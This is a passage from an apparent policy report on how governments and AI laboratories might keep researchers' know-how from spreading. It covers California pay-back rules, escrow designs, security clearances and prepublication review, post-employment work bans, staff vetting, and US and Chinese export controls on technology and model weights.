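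A San Francisco laboratory could try to write Delaware law into its share agreements, but an employee in California can generally escape such a choice unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) noted that no court had settled whether this exception survives the 2024 law against noncompetes. If it does, it would affect the people a laboratory most wants to keep, because researchers with $100 million offers are the most likely to have had a lawyer.

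California also restricts contracts that require employees to return payments. The law, AB 692, covers agreements made, amended or renewed since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Drafting Repayment Agreements Under California's AB 692* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee said employers had turned to these pay-to-leave contracts because they could not use noncompetes.

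Under California's new law, an employer that pays an existing employee a retention bonus up front cannot demand it back. It can reclaim a sign-on bonus only if the employee resigns or commits misconduct within a set period of at most two years, and only in proportion to the time remaining. A researcher who received a $3 million sign-on bonus with a two-year condition and resigned after one year would owe at most $1.5 million. In practice, employers have to hold retention bonuses until employees have earned them, and Greenberg Traurig suggests paying them in instalments or on the retention date.

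### What a project without shares could pay

A publicly funded joint project would have no shares to grant, and its aim would be to influence what researchers do after they go home, whereas a company's is to keep them from leaving. A retention bonus paid on the last day would help keep a team together during a long training run, but it would have no effect on researchers once they left.

Pensions last longer. In *Rochester Corporation v. Rochester* (1971), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court outside California, let a company withhold the pension of a man who had worked there for 24 years and then joined a competitor. Congress has since protected most ordinary American pensions from this kind of forfeiture, though an international organisation could write its own pension rules. But a 30-year-old researcher will not think much about a payment due in 35 years, and their know-how will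 have lost its value long before then.

Escrow would fit better. The project would pay part of each person's salary to a bank or other neutral holder, which would release it after a period in which the person had not joined a listed rival programme or disclosed protected information. The table compares two ways to pay out $2 million, using an illustrative shelf life of six months. It shows how much a former staff member could still lose on each date, just after any payment due then.

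| Months after leaving | Value left in the know-how | Still at stake, one payment after 24 months | Still at stake, four yearly payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $2 million | $2 million |
| 12 | 25% | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| 24 | 6% | Nothing | $1 million |
| 36 | 2% | Nothing | $0.5 million |
| 48 | Under 1% | Nothing | Nothing |

The single payment is better because it keeps the full amount at stake while the know-how is worth most. Cantor Fitzgerald's four-year schedule would spend half the money protecting knowledge that was already out of date. A longer schedule would make more sense if the know-how took 24 months, rather than six, to lose half its value.

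For 500 researchers, the escrow would total $1 billion, about a sixth of OpenAI's expected stock awards for 2025. States could afford that, though they might struggle to justify it to civil servants on ordinary pay scales. But the escrow would only make leaving more expensive. The rival's offer in the earlier example was worth $5 million to the researcher, so losing $2 million in escrow would not stop her from accepting it.

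The threat would also deter disclosure much less than taking a new job, because disclosure is hard to notice. If the chance of discovery is 10%, a person who could lose $2 million faces an expected loss of only $200,000 from talking.

### Who could refuse or reclaim the money

Withholding money is far easier for the project than recovering money it has already paid. When Cantor Fitzgerald sued two of the six former partners in Hong Kong, the court refused to bar them from their new jobs and held that the noncompete in their employment contract was unenforceable. The firm still kept their deferred pay, and the partners had to sue for it in Delaware. A joint project could likewise withhold pay from a researcher whose home courts would never enforce its rules, as long as those courts could not reach the escrow holder or the money.

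The project would need someone to decide whether a person had broken the conditions. Cantor Fitzgerald's agreement left that decision to the managing partner's "sole and absolute discretion". No member state would want a rival member to have such power over its citizens, so an independent panel would probably have to decide. Whether a researcher could appeal to a court would depend on the project's legal status.

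Secondees complicate this, because the project could withhold its own payment but not what the home employer paid. The home state could also quietly refund what its citizen lost. That would cost it $2 million a person, the same as a rival buying out the escrow in the stay-or-leave condition.

Staff based in California would pose another difficulty. A court that followed Muggill would probably void the condition against joining a competitor, although a condition that only barred disclosing secrets should have a better chance. AB 692 exempts loan repayment contracts with government agencies, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). An American agency could therefore still pay off a researcher's student debt in return for a period of service, but such debts are small compared with a frontier laboratory's pay.

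The conditions should also state that nobody loses money for criticising the project, or for reporting a danger to their own government or to an evaluator with the right to know. OpenAI's exit terms show that whoever controls a large deferred payment can use it to buy silence.

### When money is not the reason

The stay-or-leave condition counts only pay. Let M be what the researcher would pay for the non-financial benefits of leaving. The researcher then stays while U ≥ S + D + M. If a rival offers no sign-on payment and a job that pays $2 million less, S is zero and D is −$2 million. A researcher with $4 million unvested will still leave if M is more than $6 million, and no amount of unvested pay would keep some people.

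Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, did not sign its exit agreement, though this put his equity at risk. That June he and other former employees publicly accused the company of racing recklessly towards AGI (Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Klaus Fuchs gave the plutonium bomb design to the Soviet Union out of political conviction, and a larger deferred salary would hardly have changed his mind.

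M can also be negative, when people like their colleagues or believe in the work. Altman had no OpenAI equity and a salary of about $76,000 in early 2026, according to Fore, and he stayed. If people were proud to have worked on a joint project, their pride might restrain them more than the money it held in escrow.

The employee-choice doctrine assumes that a researcher can choose between taking a job and keeping a payment. A researcher whose home state orders them to join its own programme, or threatens their family, has no such choice, and withholding the escrow would only punish them for obeying.

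## Security clearances and secrecy duties that outlast the job

Someone who has handled a government's secrets can go to prison for revealing them decades after leaving the job. The duty to keep quiet comes from criminal law and from the secrecy agreement the person signed before seeing any secrets, not from the security clearance. A clearance only gives access, which ends when the person no longer needs it, normally on the last day of the job. A retired analyst whose access ended in 2006 still may not describe the secret reports she read in 2005.

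### From vetting to debriefing

In the United States, a government agency or contractor has to sponsor anyone who applies for a security clearance. The applicant completes a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and past jobs. Investigators check the answers against records and, for Top Secret access, interview people who know the applicant. An official then decides the case under guidelines called SEAD-4, which cover concerns such as foreign influence and financial trouble. Applicants normally have to be American citizens, though a foreign national with rare expertise can get limited access to material below Top Secret.

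Even after a favourable clearance decision, a person needs a work reason to see particular information and must first sign a nondisclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312 (SF-312). According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the form covers employees of contractors, licensees and grantees as well as federal staff, so an engineer at an AI company with a classified contract would sign the same form as a government analyst. Nearly 5 million people held clearances when the government revised the form in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists post *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*.

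Signatories promise never to reveal classified information unless they have checked that the recipient may have it. They also sign over to the government anything they earn from an unauthorised disclosure. These duties last for life unless the government releases the person in writing. People with access must also let investigators see their financial records while they have access and for three years afterwards.

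When cleared researchers leave, a security officer debriefs them and reminds them of the espionage laws. They return any classified material and sign a statement that they have done so and will report to the FBI anyone who asks them for secrets. If they take another cleared job within two years, the new employer can usually revive the clearance without a full investigation. The agency keeps their signed nondisclosure agreement for 50 years.

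Criminal law applies even to people who never signed a secrecy agreement. Under the US Espionage Act, disclosing national defence information can bring up to ten years in prison per count, and giving it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, death. Britain's Official Secrets Acts also bind the people they cover whether or not they sign anything, although civil servants talk of "signing" them.

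These penalties frighten people more than a lawsuit would, but they cannot make leaked information secret again. Klaus Fuchs passed British vetting several times, and by the time a court sentenced him to 14 years in 1950, the Soviet Union had tested its copy of the American bomb. Like trade-secret law, classification protects files and specific secrets much better than know-how, and the government will struggle as much as a private employer to notice when a cleared engineer tells a new colleague something over lunch.

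### Review before publication

Public disclosures are easier to catch, and American intelligence agencies require former staff to submit certain writings to them before showing anyone else. The case of Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, settled the government's power to enforce this requirement. Snepp published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it. He had promised in 1968 not to publish anything relating to the agency without its approval, and he reaffirmed his duties when he left in 1976.

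For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information, but Snepp still lost. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a U.S. Supreme Court majority held that he had violated his position of trust by skipping the review, whatever the book contained, because a former officer might not realise which details would expose a source. The CIA's director had testified that some sources had stopped working with the agency because of this book and others like it. The court imposed a constructive trust on the profits, which required Snepp to hand them over. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

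The majority chose to take Snepp's profits partly because other penalties would have been hard to use. To win punitive damages, the government might have had to reveal more secrets to a jury. Taking the profits required proof only that he had published without permission.

Justice Stevens, joined by two colleagues, objected that the review existed to protect classified information and that Snepp had revealed none. He compared the agreement to a noncompete, which courts enforce only if it is reasonable. The majority replied that private law meant to preserve competition had no bearing on a contract that protects intelligence sources. Stevens had a good point about the size of the penalty, since Snepp lost everything he earned from a book that, for the purposes of the case, contained no classified information. But if an agency could act only after proving a leak, it could not prevent one.

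Five former employees challenged the review system itself in 2019, arguing that the rules were too vague and gave officials too much power to suppress speech. They lost in the Fourth Circuit's *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021), where the judges found the rules a reasonable way to protect secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 23 May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*, the case page of a free-speech group that represented the plaintiffs. The four agencies in the lawsuit had different rules:

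| Agency | What former staff must submit before publishing | Time for review |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA or intelligence on a subject where the author had access to classified information | 30 days as a rule, longer for complex texts |
| Department of Defense | Official information on military matters, national security or subjects of significant concern to the department | Authors should allow 10 working days for articles, 30 for books |
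| National Security Agency (NSA) | Material that may not be unclassified and approved for release | 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days |

The CIA's secrecy agreement has no end date and covers fiction. An author who disagrees with a reviewer can appeal within the agency and then go to court.

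The financial penalty can apply even to people the police cannot arrest. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had fled to Russia, published a memoir in 2019 without submitting it for review. The government sued, and in 2020 won a judgment for more than $5 million in earnings from the book and paid speeches. This was possible because publishers and event organisers pay authors openly, often from the United States. A researcher who privately explains a training method to a foreign laboratory produces no manuscript to review and no royalties to seize.

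### Information that can be secret from birth

Information normally becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but the Atomic Energy Act makes all "restricted data" secret unless the government has declassified it. The Act defines restricted data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, or the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this "born secret", because the definition includes ideas that no government produced or even knew about. Someone who discloses restricted data to help a foreign nation can get life in prison.

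The government has used its power to restrict nuclear information against private researchers. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, who had advised the Atomic Energy Commission, began working on laser-driven fusion at a small company, KMS Industries. The commission treated the ideas as restricted data and held up the work, then in 1971 let KMS continue at its own expense under a contract.

A decade later, in March 1979, the government persuaded a federal judge to bar the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had put the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September after others published similar information, so no higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with free speech. The case also suggests that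 the rule is weakest when outsiders can work out the secret information.

No American statute makes AI methods secret in this way. The executive order that governs most classification covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so officials cannot simply classify a company's unpublished training method. They can order a private patent application kept secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, as the NSA briefly did in 1978 with a cipher device designed by a university professor. An AI laboratory can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent.

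Some of what AI produces might still count as restricted data. If a language model worked out an accurate warhead design, the definition would seem to include it, even though no person had written it down. But that would cover the nuclear weapon design, not the methods used to train the model.

AI code-breaking may be the first area where something closer to restricted data develops. OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, and that officials asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

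*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes rules the NSA is considering under which people in the AI industry would hold government clearances to do sensitive cryptography research and the agency would get a first look at significant findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such work, according to Reuters's two anonymous sources. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them, and noted that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make these decisions.

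A clearance requirement would determine who may do the work but would not clearly bind them to silence afterwards. The SF-312 protects only classified information, and a discovery that a company made with its own money and computers is not classified. The NSA could solve this by paying for the research or by persuading companies to accept a contract that gives the agency control of the results.

*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The companies' own announcement supports this, because if two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months, a capable foreign laboratory could probably find them too. Secrecy could still allow time to replace the weak encryption, and even a few months would be worth having.

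### Rules about the next employer

A secrecy agreement lets people work where they like as long as they don't disclose what it covers. Some governments also restrict whom former intelligence and military staff may work for. Like noncompetes, these rules restrain know-how by limiting where people can work, but the state enforces them with prison terms and does not pay people for the jobs they turn down.

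The main American rule, section 3073a of title 50 of the United States Code, covers people who held intelligence posts that their agency designated as especially sensitive. For 30 months after leaving such a post, they may not do national security, intelligence or military work for a foreign government or for a company that a foreign government controls or largely finances. The ban is permanent for work involving China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. They must also report relevant foreign jobs for five years. Officials can grant waivers from the ban, but breaking it can bring up to five years in prison.

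Know-how that loses half its value every six months will lose 97% of it during a 30-month ban, and know-how that loses half every two years will lose 58%. There seems to be no public record of a prosecution under the section, so it is hard to say how many people it has stopped.

Congress adopted these bans in 2022, after a case that prosecutors had to bring under other laws. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke had worked for American intelligence agencies or the military. They then worked in the United Arab Emirates for an American contractor licensed to serve the Emirati government. In 2016 they moved to DarkMatter, an Emirati company, as senior managers and helped build tools that could break into a phone without its owner doing anything.

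Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to break hacking laws and to export military services without a licence. In September 2021 the three men agreed to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000 respectively, cooperate with investigators, give up any clearances and never seek an American one again. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. Two of them were American citizens and Gericke was a former citizen. The settlement shows that the United States can punish people who sell their know-how abroad, but it came almost six years after the work began, and highly paid specialists might treat such sums as a business expense.

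Australia's Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act 2024 followed reports that China had recruited former Western military pilots as instructors. Former members of the Australian forces and former defence staff need permission to work for a foreign military or government, unless the country is exempt, as the United States and Britain are. Other citizens and permanent residents need permission to train a foreign military in tactics or the use of controlled military technology. Breaking either rule carries up to 20 years in prison. The act sets no single end date for the restriction on former staff, but the defence minister can exempt groups of people according to the work they did or how long ago they left. No prosecution seems to have become public yet.

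Neither country's rule would apply to most AI researchers. The American rule covers former intelligence staff, so someone who has only worked at private laboratories may join a foreign government's AI programme, subject to export controls on what they share. Australia's training offence could cover a researcher who taught a foreign military to use controlled technology, but the country's main restriction applies to defence staff. Both rules also depend on the person's own state wanting to stop them. A joint project with rival members would need to stop researchers from returning home to work for their own governments, and no government would impose that ban on its citizens.

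### Clearances in AI laboratories

No frontier laboratory seems to have published how many of its staff hold clearances. Companies that install models on classified government networks need some cleared engineers, and their security teams increasingly come from intelligence backgrounds. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 the year before. Miao (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes an OpenAI advertisement for a senior investigator with eight years of experience and a US clearance. A similar OpenAI advertisement in 2024 asked for three years of experience. These jobs involve watching researchers, and most people who train models probably have no clearance.

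The US government has begun to offer AI companies help with vetting staff, without requiring clearances. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to set up partnerships within 120 days with AI companies that want help securing their technology. That help can include personnel vetting. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

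Just Security's article proposes a graduated system in which the depth of the check depends on the harm a person could do:

- Most employees would go through only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists.
- Those who use unreleased models or run tests on biological, chemical or cyber weapons would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties.
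- The few who could copy model weights or switch off safeguards would face checks modelled on the government's SEAD-4 guidelines, followed by continuous monitoring.

This seems to suit a laboratory better than ordinary clearances do, because it considers a person's access and conduct before their nationality. It would still depend on the quality of the checks. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that the company had found no sign that he took model weights, source code or customer data.

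*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alfozan had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta, obtained permanent residence and lived in the United States for more than a decade. He was also a part-time partner in a fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology. A review of foreign business ties would have revealed the fund, but many honest immigrants have similar ties. If the charge is true, it is unclear whether anyone could have screened him out without also rejecting many of them.

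### The objections to wider vetting

An ordinary clearance requirement would exclude many of the people who build the models. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, since it includes Americans who studied abroad and immigrants who have become citizens. But *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also finds that most of the country's AI specialists with doctorates are foreign-born.

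Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argues that excluding people by nationality would harm the United States and speed up China's efforts to become independent. One reply is to make more foreign researchers eligible for clearances, and in April Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, called for a faster route to citizenship for them. But citizenship alone would not guarantee a clearance, because close relatives in a rival state can count against an applicant.

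Vetting also takes time. In 2025 a typical Top Secret case took roughly eight months from application to decision. If a new recruit's know-how halves in value every six months, about 60% of the value of what they brought from their last job would be gone before they could start on the sensitive work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most American clearances, has since begun using AI to make small decisions before a human reviews the case. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's claim of a dramatic speed-up. Faster background checks would greatly weaken the objection about delay, but they are only part of the process, and difficult cases with many foreign contacts are the most likely to need a human investigator.

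State employment law is a more immediate obstacle. A California employer that hires an outside investigator to prepare a background report must explain the inquiry, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies cannot run checks for foreign influence if candidates may read the results. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the laboratory only a recommendation. That would solve the legal problem but leave employees with less protection. People who lose a government clearance normally receive reasons and can appeal, but a researcher whom a laboratory quietly moved off a project after such a recommendation might never learn why.

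Finally, more secrecy could make AI research less open. Simon proposes keeping education and basic research open and protecting only clearly defined sensitive areas. This works well for code-breaking, where it is fairly easy to say which findings are dangerous. Sensitive training methods are harder to define, because the same technique may improve both a chatbot and a cyber weapon. If the government classified such methods, a safety researcher who wanted to publish a warning might have to wait a month or more for review and could lose the right to publish it at all.

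Vetting alone largely avoids that drawback, but it does not restrain people after they leave. A researcher who passes the strictest check and never sees classified information owes the same duties on departure as an unvetted colleague. To bind researchers for life under the SF-312, the government would have to bring the work into a classified programme, which would generally be open only to citizens. Foreign researchers who lost their places would leave with everything they had already learned, and the new secrecy agreement would not bind them.

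## Export controls on what a person knows

Export law can restrain foreign researchers who never signed a secrecy agreement and never saw a classified document. It covers technology as well as goods, and American law defines technology to include intangible information needed to develop, produce or use a product. An engineer who flies to Shanghai without even a phone can export technology by giving a lecture there, and she can also do it in California by answering a foreign colleague's question.

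### Teaching a foreign colleague

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover products and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, its deemed-export rule treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the country as an export, but does not apply to people who have become citizens or permanent residents. The rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*.

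An employer first checks whether its technology is on BIS's control list and which countries the controls cover. It then looks at the foreign employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats sharing technology with the employee as exporting it to that country. A Chinese-born engineer who has become Canadian counts as Canadian, so her employer may be free to teach her things that it would need a licence to teach a colleague with a Chinese passport.

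The employer needs the licence before the release. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide for staff at the Stanford-run physics laboratory, lists reading plans, inspecting equipment, hands-on training and even talking as forms of release. On paper, the rule covers know-how better than trade-secret law does, since nobody has to prove that the person sharing it stole anything or broke a promise.

Enforcement still depends mostly on documents. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year sentence in 2009 for letting a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with data from an Air Force drone project. Prosecutors used the stricter rules for military technology and had project reports and emails as evidence. In 2014 the Californian equipment maker Intevac paid $115,000 after a Russian employee gained access to controlled drawings. One of the few routine checks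 is a visa form. Since 2011, employers sponsoring common types of skilled worker have had to state on it whether the job requires a deemed-export licence.

### Published work and fundamental research

The regulations do not cover published information or fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers intend to publish and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. For this reason, Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* advises that most of its research involves no deemed export, even though many foreign students work in its laboratories.

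The fundamental-research exclusion doesn't cover methods that a frontier AI company keeps to itself. Before Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, a government could in principle have required a licence to explain them to a foreigner, but after publication anyone could explain them without a licence. A company can therefore lift the restriction from its own staff by publishing a method, and a rival can lift it by publishing the same method.

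### Americans in Chinese chip factories

In October 2022 the United States took a different approach, restricting what people could do regardless of where their knowledge came from. BIS (2022) announced that "U.S. persons" would need a licence for activities that support the development or production of certain chips in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and anyone physically in the United States. The restriction applied even if the equipment and technology involved were entirely foreign.

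The current version is section 744.6 of the export regulations, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. An American needs a licence to send, transfer or service items that he knows a Chinese company will use to develop or make chips at a factory that produces advanced chips. Items include technology, so passing on a manufacturing recipe counts. BIS refuses the licence by default. Clerical work, published information and fundamental research are exempt.

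Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in listed friendly countries are also exempt, as long as no Chinese company owns a majority. Within days of the original rule, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and this exemption now protects such employees. Whether the rule restricts an American therefore depends mainly on which employer they choose. Unlike a noncompete, the rule has no end date.

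Many of the people affected were born in China, studied in the United States and returned to build companies. Gordon (2022) reported in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* that the rule could affect hundreds of executives. The Wall Street Journal searched the disclosures and websites of 16 Chinese chip companies and found 43 Americans in senior posts, according to Jeong's *What about US export controls*.

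Some Chinese companies reacted within days. The toolmaker Naura told its American engineers to stop their research. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading maker of memory chips, asked Americans in core posts to resign, and several had left before the end of October, according to Jeong's *US Export Controls Leave No Choice*. A senior engineer there said some of the Americans had been responsible for breakthroughs in flash memory. Other Americans kept their jobs, as TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reported. There seems to be no public count of the people who left the industry.

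People at the toolmaker AMEC responded to the rule in different ways. Gerald Yin, who had worked in Silicon Valley for two decades, founded the company in Shanghai in 2004 with 15 engineers from there. Months after the rule, two naturalised Americans resigned from its board for what they called personal reasons. One of them, Huang Qing, left the company, but the other, Du Zhiyou, stayed as deputy general manager and a core technical employee, according to Zhang in *Tech war*. Later resignations cut the core technical team from nine people to seven, Tom's Hardware reported in *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*.

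Yin kept his company, AMEC, and gave up his American citizenship. AMEC's 2022 annual report listed him as American and its 2024 report listed him as Chinese, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). AMEC's revenue in the first half of 2025 was 43.9% higher than a year earlier.

These cases are good evidence that a rule based on citizenship can move people out of jobs quickly, but much weaker evidence that it holds back know-how. The engineers who left YMTC and AMEC had already spent years teaching their colleagues, and Yin's experience stayed in Shanghai. Other parts of the same controls cut off foreign equipment, which brought Chinese toolmakers new customers, so AMEC's growth can't show how much the departures hurt it. The rule would probably be more effective if a government applied it before people had built an industry elsewhere, because fewer of them would have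 to choose between their citizenship and their life's work.

### AI know-how and model weights

The American rule for chip factories has no equivalent for ordinary work on AI models. An American may generally join a commercial Chinese AI company and help it train a chatbot, as long as she doesn't pass on controlled technology.

For military work, Section 744.6 also bars US persons from supporting weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries without a licence. Support here includes any employment that they know may help. In May 2025 BIS warned that this could cover training AI models for such users. The ban on support for military intelligence is the closest American export law comes to controlling AI know-how itself, because a researcher would break it even if she contributed only her judgement.

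Whether a foreign researcher in an American laboratory needs a licence to learn something from colleagues depends mainly on whether the control list covers it. The list describes chips in detail but does not name methods of training language models, so a Chinese citizen in San Francisco can usually learn those methods without a licence. Even for chips, BIS exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements when it tightened the controls in October 2023, partly because chip companies employ so many foreign engineers.

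American technology remains subject to the regulations after it leaves the country. In January 2025 BIS added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations. A researcher who learned an unpublished training method in California, went home to Beijing and explained it to Zhipu would in principle need a licence, whatever his citizenship, though a violation would probably be hard to detect.

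Model weights were briefly on the control list. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a control called 4E091, which Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes as a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced models. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and whose developers had not published the weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

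Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS stopped enforcing it but left it on the books for well over a year (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls*, 2026). *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that Commerce has now formally repealed it. The rule that took effect on 19 November mainly covers hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for chips in data centres that sell significant computing power to Chinese companies, along with changes for chip design and manufacturing. The new rule doesn't appear to replace the control on model weights.

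### Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026

The Commerce Department can require a licence for a technology that is not on a control list. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and avoids the public consultation that a new rule would need. On 12 June 2026 the department sent one to Anthropic about its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

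Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign-national employees and those of certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. The order therefore barred foreign staff from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from the other model for 18 days.

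Its legal basis was doubtful. For years BIS had told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the code or the underlying technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a person who sends a prompt and gets an answer sees neither the weights nor the design, so the company has released nothing. The government's best reply is that a rival can use distillation, training its own model on a large number of another model's answers. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds.

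Anthropic's foreign engineers were in a weaker legal position than its customers because some of them worked with the weights. The essay accepts that giving someone access to weights probably is a release. But the order could not restrict what the engineers already knew about how the company had trained the models. If any of them had resigned that week, the letter would not have stopped them from joining a laboratory in their home countries.

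### China's rules on its own technology

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use items, meaning goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), issued under that law, also covers these items. It defines export control to include both transferring them out of mainland China and Chinese citizens providing them to foreign organisations or individuals. Read literally, the second part covers a Chinese engineer who explains a controlled technology to a British colleague in London.

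The exporter needs a licence for anything on the dual-use list, and the commerce ministry has 45 working days to decide. If the researcher's knowledge loses half its value every six months, it would lose about a fifth of its value during a wait that long. The ministry can also impose temporary controls on unlisted technology for up to two years at a time, with at most two extensions, so it could restrict a new AI method for six years without adding it to the list. Exporting without permission can bring a fine of up to ten times the illegal revenue.

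A separate catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export and others that need a permit. In August 2020 the government added AI entries to the second group, including speech synthesis, voice-controlled interfaces, automated marking of exams and the recommendation of content to individual users. The last of these gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok, whose owner, ByteDance, was then under American pressure to sell it. Revisions in 2023 and 2025 mostly covered other industries, such as rare earths and batteries. No published entry seems to cover methods for training large language models by name.

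An exporter of a restricted technology needs preliminary approval before serious negotiations and a licence after signing a contract. This process suits the sale of a company much better than a researcher's change of job, which may involve no technology contract. Officials tried to close that gap for rare earths in October 2025, when China's commerce ministry announced that technology exports could include teaching, joint research, consulting and employment, and barred Chinese citizens from giving substantial help to foreign rare-earth production without permission. The ministry suspended the measure a month later under a trade truce with Washington, so there is little evidence of how it would have worked. But it closely resembled the American rule for chip engineers, and Beijing could write a similar one for AI.

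Since 15 September 2026, China has also been able to bar its citizens from leaving the country if they break the export rules in ways that may endanger its technological security, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

### Why the controls leak

A control list works best for things with measurable properties. Officials can define a chip by its speed, and the Biden administration defined model weights by the computing power used to train them. Know-how has no comparable measure. A list that covered all knowledge of training large models would catch much of what a university teaches, while one that named a particular secret, such as an unpublished way of filtering data, would show rivals what to look for.

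Enforcement is harder still. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, as there are for goods with serial numbers. That goes a little too far, because the 2022 rule did move people by restricting where they worked, which an outsider can often see on a company's website. But conversations leave no such trace, and former colleagues from different countries will go on talking for years.

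Each state also controls only the transfers it regards as a loss. American law restricts what a Chinese researcher may learn in California, but China has no reason to punish him for bringing it home, and the United States would hardly object if an American returned from Shanghai with something useful. Washington also can't extend its chip rule to everyone. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* points out that BIS can't impose a "foreign persons" version and instead offers exemptions to partner countries that adopt equivalent controls.

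In a joint project that included rivals, the host would have to license the exchange of knowledge in advance, or the staff could not work together. It could still keep some people out of some rooms. Once a Chinese or British participant had learned a method, however, the host's only remaining controls would be the licence conditions and the rules on passing American technology to others, which are hard to enforce against someone living abroad. The United States could restrain its own citizens for longer by extending the chip rule to AI work for foreign programmes. The rule would then bind an American who moved to a third country until she gave up her citizenship.

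## China's travel approvals and exit bans for AI staff

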